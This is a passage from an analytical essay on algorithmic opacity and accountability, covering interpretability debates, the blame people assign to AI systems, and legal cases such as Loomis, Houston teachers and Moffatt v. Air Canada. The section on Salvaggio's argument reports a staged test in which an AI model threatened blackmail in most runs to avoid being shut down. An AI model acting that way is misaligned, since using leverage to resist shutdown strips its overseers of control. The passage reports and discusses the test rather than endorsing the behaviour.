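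Lipton separates simulatability from "decomposability", which requires that each part of a model has a meaning one can put into words. Selbst and Barocas deliberately set decomposability aside. A network that learns from raw images can develop internal features that match no human concept, but they say that in lending and similar fields, experts choose the inputs by hand and each input has a name. That restriction was reasonable for an article about credit, but it means their definition leaves out much of what makes a language model hard to follow, since its inputs are pieces of text and it develops its own features during training.

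Inscrutable models may also have been less common than the 2010s debate implied. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* notes that many decision systems use simpler models, such as decision trees, and suggests that people may overestimate the problem of opacity.

### The model that thought asthma was protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project on the cost of healthcare. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records, the network rated a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time. Logistic regression, which scores patients with a weighted sum much like the bank's points, did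 so 77% of the time.

The project also tried a method that produces rules people can read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home, where they would have been in much greater danger.

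The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthmatics. But they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive prompt treatment and so look safe in the records. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but somebody could correct it simply by changing the weight on asthma from negative to positive.

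Later work supported their caution. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the records of 14,199 of the patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model adds up contributions from each fact about a patient and from a few pairs of facts, so a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk on the same research, reports the belief that the 1990s network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the readable method had produced no rules about them.

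This history poses a difficulty for Kroll's argument. The researchers had both kinds of understanding he describes, since they knew what the network was for, had designed the training and had measured the results. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem either, because asthmatics in those records did survive more often, and a model that predicted this would have scored better. The researchers learned of the problem from a rule that someone could read.

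Besides reading the rule, someone had to know that asthma is dangerous for a person with pneumonia and find out how hospitals treat asthmatics. Neither fact was in the model. Ananny and Crawford would call that looking across. Whether the model needs repair also depends on its purpose. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care. It needs repair only if it will guide treatment.

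### Snow, and the stories people tell about it

The other standard example is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built in this fault to see whether people would notice it, although Selbst and Barocas describe the program as a deep-learning model in which researchers discovered the fault. Ribeiro's team picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

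Their method, LIME, explains one answer at a time. It makes many altered copies of a photograph, for instance with patches blanked out, and runs the model on each. Then it fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's answers on those copies. The patches with the largest weights serve as the explanation.

The researchers showed ten of the model's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the model, and 12 suggested it might be using snow or the background. After seeing the explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The group was small, and no comparison group answered twice without explanations, so looking a second time may account for part of the change.

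Selbst and Barocas think the example persuades people easily because everyone can tell a story about it, that wolves live in snowy places and so their photographs contain snow. They admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which of the two animals had the snow, and they conclude that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. They could have gone further, because the story is false. The snow was there because the researchers had chosen the photographs that way. A record of how they collected the training data would show this, but the model itself would not.

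Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues makes a better case for looking inside. They trained two models to tell Christian from atheist writing. The original collection of documents contained clues, such as authors' names, that were useless anywhere else, and the researchers removed many of them before training the second model. On held-back documents from that collection, the first model was right 94.0% of the time and the second 88.6%. On web pages from elsewhere, the first was right 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%. A buyer who compared the original test scores would have picked the worse model. Ordinary people recruited online, who saw which words each model relied on, were good at picking the better one.

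### A rule that is merely strange

Asthma and snow are easy cases, because anyone with some medical knowledge or common sense can see that the rules are wrong. Selbst and Barocas ask what an expert should do if the pneumonia model had linked survival to skin cancer. No familiar explanation connects the two, but the link might still be real, so deleting it just because it looks odd would be a mistake.

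They call this problem nonintuitiveness, meaning that intuition gives no guidance about a rule at all. They distinguish it from unintuitive results, which are unexpected but make sense once explained, and counterintuitive results, which are the opposite of what people expect. They cite a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed in their jobs longer. That rule is simple enough for a child to apply, so it passes the simulatability test. An executive at the company concerned explained the finding by saying that people who install their own browser are informed consumers who make active choices. One could as easily have explained the opposite finding by saying that people who dislike defaults get restless.

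Some critics would allow only rules that rest on causes. Selbst and Barocas reply that causes can be as hard to understand as correlations, especially in human behaviour, where mood, sleep and food may all affect what a person does. Proving a cause would make a prediction more reliable, but it would not make it easier to say whether a lender ought to use that prediction.

In practice people apply a default to rules they can't make sense of, without examining them, and different professions choose opposite defaults. Caruana removes the rules that are plainly wrong and keeps the rest. Some legal scholars would keep only the rules that plainly make sense, at least when a model puts a protected group at a disadvantage. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects applicants by their taste in music, which correlates with both job performance and, say, race. If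 the employer can't explain why musical taste predicts performance, Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is using it as a stand-in for race. Selbst and Barocas object that taste and performance might both depend on an unmeasured third trait.

### Asking developers to show their work

Selbst and Barocas want to replace the question "does this rule make sense to me?" with "why is this the rule?" They look for the answer in the development process, so they would require developers to document their goals and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how the organisation turns the model's outputs into decisions.

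A lender may want to avoid defaults, earn as much as possible, or reach people whom other lenders overlook, and each aim leads to different data or a different target for the model to predict. Lenders also use the same output in different ways. One might automatically refuse anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use an accurate prediction of default to find vulnerable people and charge them more than their risk justifies, and people could object to that without knowing anything about the model.

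Selbst and Barocas describe two ways of obtaining such records. A firm could publish an impact statement before it uses a system, modeled on the environmental impact statements that US law has required since 1970. The statement would cover the options the developers rejected, including doing nothing, and the effects they expected from each. Or the firm could keep the records private until something such as a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry requires it to disclose them, which European data protection law already provides for in some cases.

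Selbst and Barocas illustrate the benefit of documentation with an imaginary trial. A lender scores applicants by their social media activity, journalists find that Black applicants do worse, and some rejected applicants sue. Their lawyer asks the engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. She can only reply that "the data says so", and if the law requires an intuitive link, the lender loses. With a documented process, she might be able to show that her team had tested the model with and without the social media data and that including it narrowed the racial gap. In that case, a court that insisted on intuitive rules would have preserved the wider gap. The documents might instead show that more sensible data existed but cost too much. Selbst and Barocas find that excuse harder to judge and think a court should weigh it case by case.

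The engineer's comparison doesn't require anyone to have read the model's rules, and she could have made it just as well with the bank's 12,301 weights. Selbst and Barocas's position is therefore closer to Kroll's than they seem to notice, although they still call solving inscrutability a necessary step. The pneumonia project shows why they should keep that step. No design document would have mentioned the asthma rule, just as none would have mentioned the well-dressed borrowers in Kroll's credit example, and developers can document what a model has learned by itself only after someone has discovered it.

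Selbst and Barocas concede that documentation will not solve every problem, and that some models will "both defy intuition and resist normative clarity". They hope that as documentation accumulates, common mistakes will become known and checking for them will become part of ordinary care. That would begin to provide the standard of responsible conduct that Kroll's idea of malpractice needs.

### Who reads the file, and who writes it

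Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience, meaning people who are able and willing to examine them. They draw on Kolkman's fieldwork, which followed eight models in government and industry over two and a half years. The British government let anyone inspect its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions, but its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that openness had made people less inclined to dispute the results. This was only their impression, and there was no closed version to compare it with, but it is plausible because a label such as "open-source" can persuade people that somebody else has checked the model.

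Kemper and Kolkman found that insiders also had gaps in their knowledge. One developer of Pensim2, a British model of pensions, had worked with its spreadsheets but had "no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place". One of Pensim2's outside reviewers was the US Congressional Budget Office, which was unlikely to question the approach because it uses the same type of model. Pensim2 was hardly inscrutable in Selbst and Barocas's sense. Somebody had worked out those parameters by a standard statistical method, and the developer could have learned how from a decent record.

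Better tools can let more people examine a model. In the experiment with religious writing, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with no training in machine learning to mark words that a model should ignore. After just under 11 minutes of work over three rounds, the workers had produced a model that did much better on the outside web pages. But the researchers paid these workers and gave them a display designed for the task, whereas a borrower who is refused a loan is not paid to audit the bank.

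A firm can also fill in every heading of its documentation and change nothing. Selbst (2021) later took up this difficulty in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. He accepts that only the firms building a system have the knowledge to assess it, so they will always have discretion over what the assessment covers, and a regulator will need their willing cooperation. He proposes that regulators study how the industry works and ask for information at the "pause points" in development, when firms can most easily hand it over. That may help with a firm that means well but finds the requirements baffling. It does less about a firm with something to hide, where the threat of a lawsuit matters more because a lawyer can question the people who wrote the documentation.

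The four positions differ more about the facts than about what to do:

| | Can a system be inscrutable? | Main causes of opacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroll | Not wholly, because whoever deploys it has reasons for thinking it fit | Controllers' power, and their choice of methods that are hard to follow | Demand the design record and measure the outcomes |
| Ananny and Crawford | Yes, sometimes even to its creators | Scale, speed and constant change, along with organisations that outlast or bury disclosure | Look across the people, rules and code, and ask whether anyone should build the system |
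| Selbst and Barocas | Yes, when nobody can run the model in their head; a readable rule may still be nonintuitive | Complex rules with many variables, and patterns that fit no familiar story | Explain the rules where possible, and make developers document their choices |
| Kemper and Kolkman | Yes, in part, even to experts | Complexity, rapid replacement and a shortage of informed readers | Recruit and keep a critical audience |

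## How could calling a system unknowable protect its makers?

Experts can be truthful when they admit they don't understand a system, and the admission can still serve as an excuse. Ananny and Crawford (2018) accepted that a system can baffle the people who built it. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) concluded that when experts say this publicly, it shields the makers, provided the system also seems to be right.

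### Magic that gets the right answer

Campolo and Crawford start from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described modern life as disenchanted. He meant that modern people assume "no mysterious incalculable forces" are at work, and therefore that people could in principle master anything by calculation. Most tram passengers have no idea what makes the tram move, but they assume that somebody knows.

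Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, fits only half of this picture. It consists entirely of calculation, yet experts cannot explain why it works as well as it does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "still a kind of magic", and François Chollet of Google described ad hoc changes to learning algorithms as "folklore and magic spells". Campolo and Crawford use "enchanted determinism" for talk that joins this mystery to a promise of accuracy. "Enchanted" refers to the idea that deep learning lies beyond present science, and "determinism" to the idea that it can detect who people are and what they will do. Unlike ordinary hype, which covers up a product's failures, enchanted determinism sets in when a system succeeds, at least by the measure its makers chose.

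People who hear that a system is right, and that nobody can say why, have a reason to accept its decisions but no reasoning to dispute. If they could read the system's reasons, they could dispute them, as a rejected applicant could dispute a bank's points score. Mystery alone would not have this effect, because people would think a system that was often wrong was broken and ignore it.

One of their examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. Wang and Kosinski took photographs from an American dating site whose users had stated their sexual orientation, hired online workers to check the gender and race of each face, and kept only white faces. An existing neural network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler model used those numbers to classify the person as gay or straight. They reported that the model was right 81% of the time for men and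 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. They couldn't establish what the model had relied on, and concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than people can notice or interpret.

Those percentages depend on choices that people made, not just on facts about faces. Users of a dating site decide how to present themselves, so the model may have relied on grooming or pose. Wang and Kosinski also allowed only two genders and two orientations. The 81% figure overstates how well the model would work in practice. Suppose it were right about 81% of gay men and 81% of straight men, and that 50 men in every 1,000 were gay. It would identify about 41 of the 50 gay men, but it would also label about 180 of the 950 straight men as gay. More than four in five of the men it labelled gay would therefore be straight.

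Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might explain the result. That theory is disputed, and they claimed only that their findings were consistent with it. Campolo and Crawford object that a correlation nobody could interpret had replaced a scientific explanation. They also point to the danger for people in countries where homosexuality is illegal. Wang and Kosinski defended the study by saying that governments and companies seemed to be using such tools already, so the public needed a warning. Campolo and Crawford argue that calling systems unknowable puts them beyond responsibility by giving their makers an excuse: "how could we have known?" Yet people chose the photographs, the labels and the question, and they could have decided not to ask it.

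Campolo and Crawford show that designers can use a system's inscrutability as an excuse, but not that the excuse works. They analyse what people say about deep learning and don't document a designer who escaped blame this way. Some of their quotations come from technical papers, where researchers admitted a gap in theory to colleagues who wanted to close it. The same admission would do more to deflect criticism in a press release. Campolo and Crawford welcome research on explaining networks, though they ask whom the explanations are for. They also accept that designers may not fully understand or control what their systems do, so their charge doesn't depend on Kroll's claim that somebody always understands the system.

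### Instructions that a company could publish

Enchanted determinism was an argument about classifiers and game-playing programs. In *The Black Box Myth*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) makes a similar case about language models, arguing that the industry confuses interpretability with transparency. Interpretability concerns how the weights turn one piece of text into another. Salvaggio grants that this is a real black box, and that Amodei describes it accurately when writing about Anthropic's research. Transparency concerns things the company already knows: its training data, its criteria for assessing that data, its rules for altering a user's text before the model receives it or an answer before the user sees it, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the company gives the model for every conversation.

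Salvaggio's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth about the universe. Salvaggio thinks Grok was a standard language model that got its distinctive character from a line in its system prompt telling it to give "truthful and based insights" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid to offend). People can read and debate that instruction without knowing the model's weights.

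Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a chatbot, and customers complain that it steers them towards expensive loans. The cause might be an instruction to mention the premium loan first, or a pattern the model learned in training. The bank can quickly check its own instructions, and it should not tell customers that the chatbot is a mystery until it has checked them and published the result.

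Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has compared language models to people, who can follow rules and explain themselves even though nobody understands their brains neuron by neuron. Salvaggio partly agrees, but he complains that outsiders don't know which rules the models follow. He says this is "not a black box" but "just a policy decision."

He overreaches when he suggests that the rest is also fairly well understood because a model responds to text by generating similar text. He uses this to explain why Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 84% of runs of a staged test, arguing that the testers had written a scene that invited it. The scene surely mattered, but the same explanation would have fitted if the model had accepted being shut down every time, so it doesn't account for the 84%. Publishing prompts and data would expose many decisions that companies now hide, but it wouldn't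 show what training had put into the weights.

### Four uses of not knowing

Critics tend to run together several advantages that a maker can get from mystery:

- The maker can claim that nobody could have foreseen a harm. This is the excuse that Campolo and Crawford put into words, and Kroll meant much the same when he wrote of apologising for failures in advance.
- The maker, or whoever uses the system, can blame the machine. In 2020 Stanford Medical Center gave early Covid vaccine doses to only seven of its more than 1,300 resident doctors. Its leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms", as Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recounts.
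- The maker can talk about a future danger so large that present harms look minor beside it.
- The maker can sell the mystery. Salvaggio remarks that, without awe, a technology that nobody controls is simply a shoddy one.

People who have already caused harm can defend themselves by claiming surprise or blaming the machine. Awe at the system and warnings of future danger can influence lawmakers and buyers before anything has gone wrong, and a company may benefit from them without being accused of anything.

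In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch says he thinks warnings of future danger have served the AI industry best. He begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to ask for more research, and other industries copied them. AI executives, he argues, took a new approach by volunteering that their products might one day wipe out civilisation.

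Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Official documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning of catastrophe that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had published in May. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that executives could present themselves as the only people able to harness what they had made. This combines a claim that the technology is mysterious with a claim to control it, much as enchanted determinism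 does.

The sequence of events fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it would also fit sincere alarm. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and politicians could have become worried about it without any lobbying. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives met and agreed on a plan, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the message working. The outcome in Brussels is harder for his account to explain. The AI Act became law in 2024 with extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not contained, so in this case concern about large risks gave the companies more obligations.

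### Whom people blame

An excuse protects a maker only if other people accept it. Experiments on whether they do have had mixed results, and they provide little evidence on the point that matters most to the critics.

The clearest support comes from *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, which reports eight studies with more than 3,900 people. Participants read about hiring decisions that discriminated against women, made by either a human recruiter or an algorithm. They felt less outrage when an algorithm had made the decisions, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to people's doubt that an algorithm can be motivated by prejudice. So blaming the machine may well help a company, but this effect doesn't depend on the machine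 being mysterious. Nobody would suspect the bank's points score of prejudice either, even though any clerk can understand it.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested opacity more directly, in three studies with 1,153 people. In the first, 209 people read about an AI system that had rejected Taylor, a software developer. The system gave no reason in some versions, cited her lack of experience in others, and cited her being a woman in the rest. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and the hiring company deserved. The study detected no difference in blame between the versions with no reason and those citing inexperience. The sexist reason increased the blame on the developer and the company but not on the system. In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI system had classed a woman with symptoms of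 a heart attack as non-critical, and they again blamed the developer most when the system gave a sexist reason.

In these studies, giving no reason did not by itself protect anyone from blame, though groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal a slight effect. But in the first study, people blamed the developer and user of the openly sexist system more than those of the system that gave no reason. Opacity can therefore protect a company with something to hide by concealing the evidence, even if it doesn't reduce blame in general.

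In IAI's *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr argues that humanising descriptions of AI, starting with the name "artificial intelligence", change how people understand a machine's agency. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice had put several people in hospital and killed one. One version described the program as the agent that made the error, and the other described it as a tool that a company had created. In a statistical model that adjusted for the students' experience with AI, students held the company slightly less responsible when the program was the agent. This is weak evidence, because the company's unadjusted average score was higher in that version, at 72 out of 100 compared with 69.

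Joo's three studies, with 180, 163 and 101 people, help to explain why results vary. In one, some participants read about a vaccine-allocating AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who owned a dog and liked *Star Wars*, and others read about a nameless program. People blamed the humanlike AI more. In the two studies where participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the parties, more blame for the AI went with less for the company. In the study where they rated each party separately, the company's blame did not fall. When the total is fixed, more blame for the AI must mean less for someone else, so part of the apparent shift may be arithmetic. Mello et al. report a strong link in a study of 430 people, in which participants who held an AI assistant more responsible held its maker less so (a correlation of −0.68, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off). This correlation does not show that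 a company's wording produced either opinion.

The largest of the experiments on wording found almost no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people before and after they read several pages about AI. Most read about either language models or recommendation systems, in humanlike or plain terms, and ranked the user, the developer and the system by responsibility for various harms. The evidence favoured no effect of wording on how responsible people thought the developer was. Both versions of the language-model text included the statement that nobody fully understands these models, so Hou and colleagues didn't test the effect of that statement. Lima and colleagues didn't test it either, because although their system gave no reason, its fictional makers never claimed not to understand it. None of these comparisons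 isolates the critics' central suspicion, that a maker gains by professing ignorance.

When a machine is given some of the blame, that share may end up falling on people other than its makers. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it most of the fault for deleting the data and "wouldn't put separate blame" on the company, which had not been directly involved in the deletion.

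Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. One juror's two answers went like this:

| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
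| What the juror decided | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Many jurors had scaled up everyone's portion proportionally, but the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase in 26 of the 95 judgements where the comparison was possible. Company lawyers need not persuade a jury that a machine is entirely to blame, because even a small share of blame for the machine can reduce the payment to the victim.

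*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people are sometimes reluctant to blame the machine. In four studies, about 1,800 people considered a bank's lending team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. They assigned a human team member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They apparently thought the AI had less freedom to act. This counts against the idea that people accept "the machine did it" as an excuse, but the extra responsibility fell on the employee, and the comparison did not include whoever built the AI.

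### Do warnings sell?

The charge that fear is good for business also comes from inside the industry. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that it gave only a few partners access, and Amodei repeated a warning that AI could cause a serious employment crisis. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Altman runs a competitor, and both he and Amodei signed the warning of May 2023. But he has a point about the effect, since calling a product too powerful for general release makes it sound impressive.

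If warnings are advertising, though, the public has responded badly to them. Axios reported that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that opponents and other obstacles had blocked or delayed 48 data-centre projects, worth over $150 billion, in 2025. Hou and colleagues found a similar reaction on a small scale when they gave 97 of their participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing, but they held developers about as responsible as before. That comparison did not include a separate group reading neutral articles.

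In an August 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's distrust. He blamed a decades-long loss of trust in companies, governments and the tech industry, and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Amodei's explanation addresses the claim that warnings have frightened customers away, but not Salvaggio's argument, because the same warning can frighten a voter and impress an investor or a defence ministry.

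A better reply is that some makers ask for rules that would bind them. In the essay where Amodei admitted that nobody can explain a language model's choices, he also called for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. In June 2025 he argued in the *New York Times* against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. That September Anthropic endorsed a California bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A company that called its systems unknowable only to protect itself would have little reason to support such a reporting requirement.

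The suspicious reading still holds in a weaker form. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would burden a smaller rival, and a duty to publish a safety plan is much lighter than liability for harm. Companies can also back away from their requests for regulation. Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, then told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the country's lead. Asking whether a company supports a specific rule that would burden it is more useful than guessing at its motives. By that test, Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts for more than a signature on a general warning.

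Public warnings also make it harder for a company to claim that it could not have foreseen a harm. If a company has said that its models may deceive users and one of them does, an opposing lawyer could cite the warning in court. The company can still claim surprise at harms its warnings left out. For example, a company that has warned only about extinction could say it did not foresee that its hiring tool would reject women.

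## Do courts and lawmakers accept "nobody can explain it" as a defence?

Judges have had to decide who loses out when nobody explains a machine's output. A company that says nobody can explain its system may be guarding a trade secret, may have a system that really is inscrutable, or may mean that the machine acted on its own. The best-known court cases have mostly involved trade secrets, while regulators have dealt more directly with real inscrutability.

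### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a score from COMPAS, the program that ProPublica audited in Florida. COMPAS had rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

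Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not say how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen the same score as the judge, along with 21 questions and answers about his record, and he could check those answers or argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

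The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that the weights are secret, that some studies question how COMPAS treats minority offenders, and that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population.

Even if all 21 answers were correct, Loomis couldn't tell how much his 12 earlier arrests had counted toward his score, or whether the program had calculated it correctly. The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis thought it counted as a risk factor, while the state said the program only compared him with other men. The warnings don't solve this problem, because a judge who knows the weights are secret still can't tell how far to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed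 with the outcome, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief about the tool, and the court had refused.

Northpointe's secrecy therefore disadvantaged Loomis. But nobody told the court that COMPAS was beyond human understanding, and the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

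### Teachers who could not check their scores

A federal judge in Texas took a harder line on secrecy in 2017. Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. SAS divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and the district classed anyone at −2 or below as ineffective. With a standard error of 2, a result of −3.98 would give −1.99 and avoid that label, while −4.02 would give −2.01 and receive it. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers, and between 20% and 25% of them left in each of three school years.

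SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district never verified the scores, and it admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access than any teacher. The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong, because it would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

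In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeal court ruled in 1982 that this was unfair. The district objected that the Constitution gave the teachers no power to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith accepted this, but said that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". On this reasoning, a public employer could not dismiss people because of a number they could not check, even if the method behind it was a trade secret.

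Smith allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled that October, before a final judgment, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the use of such scores for dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. Smith had dismissed a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure, because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools.

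Smith mentioned *Loomis* in a footnote as a case in which the score had not determined the outcome, whereas Houston had made low scores an official reason for not renewing a contract. Katherine Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* describes a wider problem. The people who set an organisation's goals, write its criteria and apply them to cases have to explain their work to one another, and a tool that nobody can follow disrupts this. Houston also had this problem, because its managers were enforcing a standard that they could not have explained to their own hearing officers.

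### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada came closer to blaming its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

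In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

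Opacity played little part in this case, although the case is often cited as proof that companies can't use AI to avoid responsibility. The airline never claimed that the chatbot's answer was inexplicable, and it did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Rivers decided the case on fault, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. He needed little evidence for that, because the airline's own website contradicted the chatbot. An airline that could show careful testing would have had a better defence. Rivers's ruling, on a small claim, does not bind other courts.

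### Reasons for refusing a loan

Lawmakers can require an explanation before any dispute arises. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s law, American lenders who refuse credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice that gives the reasons or says how to obtain them. The Act's Regulation B requires the specific, principal reasons. As the law firm Cooley pointed out in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation also requires lenders to name the factor that counted, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The notice therefore addresses secrecy, but it doesn't have to explain what Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive rules.

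A bank that uses the points score from earlier sections can write this notice in a minute. If it uses the network with 12,301 weights, it has no list of reasons to copy out. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, said in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that the duty was the same whatever technology a lender used. In a passage quoted by the law firm Orrick (2022), the CFPB acknowledged that even a model's developers might not know the reasoning behind its outputs. It concluded that lenders could not lawfully use a technology that left them unable to give the required reasons.

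Here the regulator was dealing with real inscrutability, and it placed the full burden on the lender. Kroll's argument leads to much the same rule, but the CFPB reached it without denying that a model's makers may be unable to understand it. In a second circular (2023), the CFPB said that lenders could not rely on its sample form by ticking one of the printed reasons when none fitted the case.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents. The notice said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons.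 But the regulator is no longer on record as rejecting complexity as an excuse. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits.

### A right to an explanation
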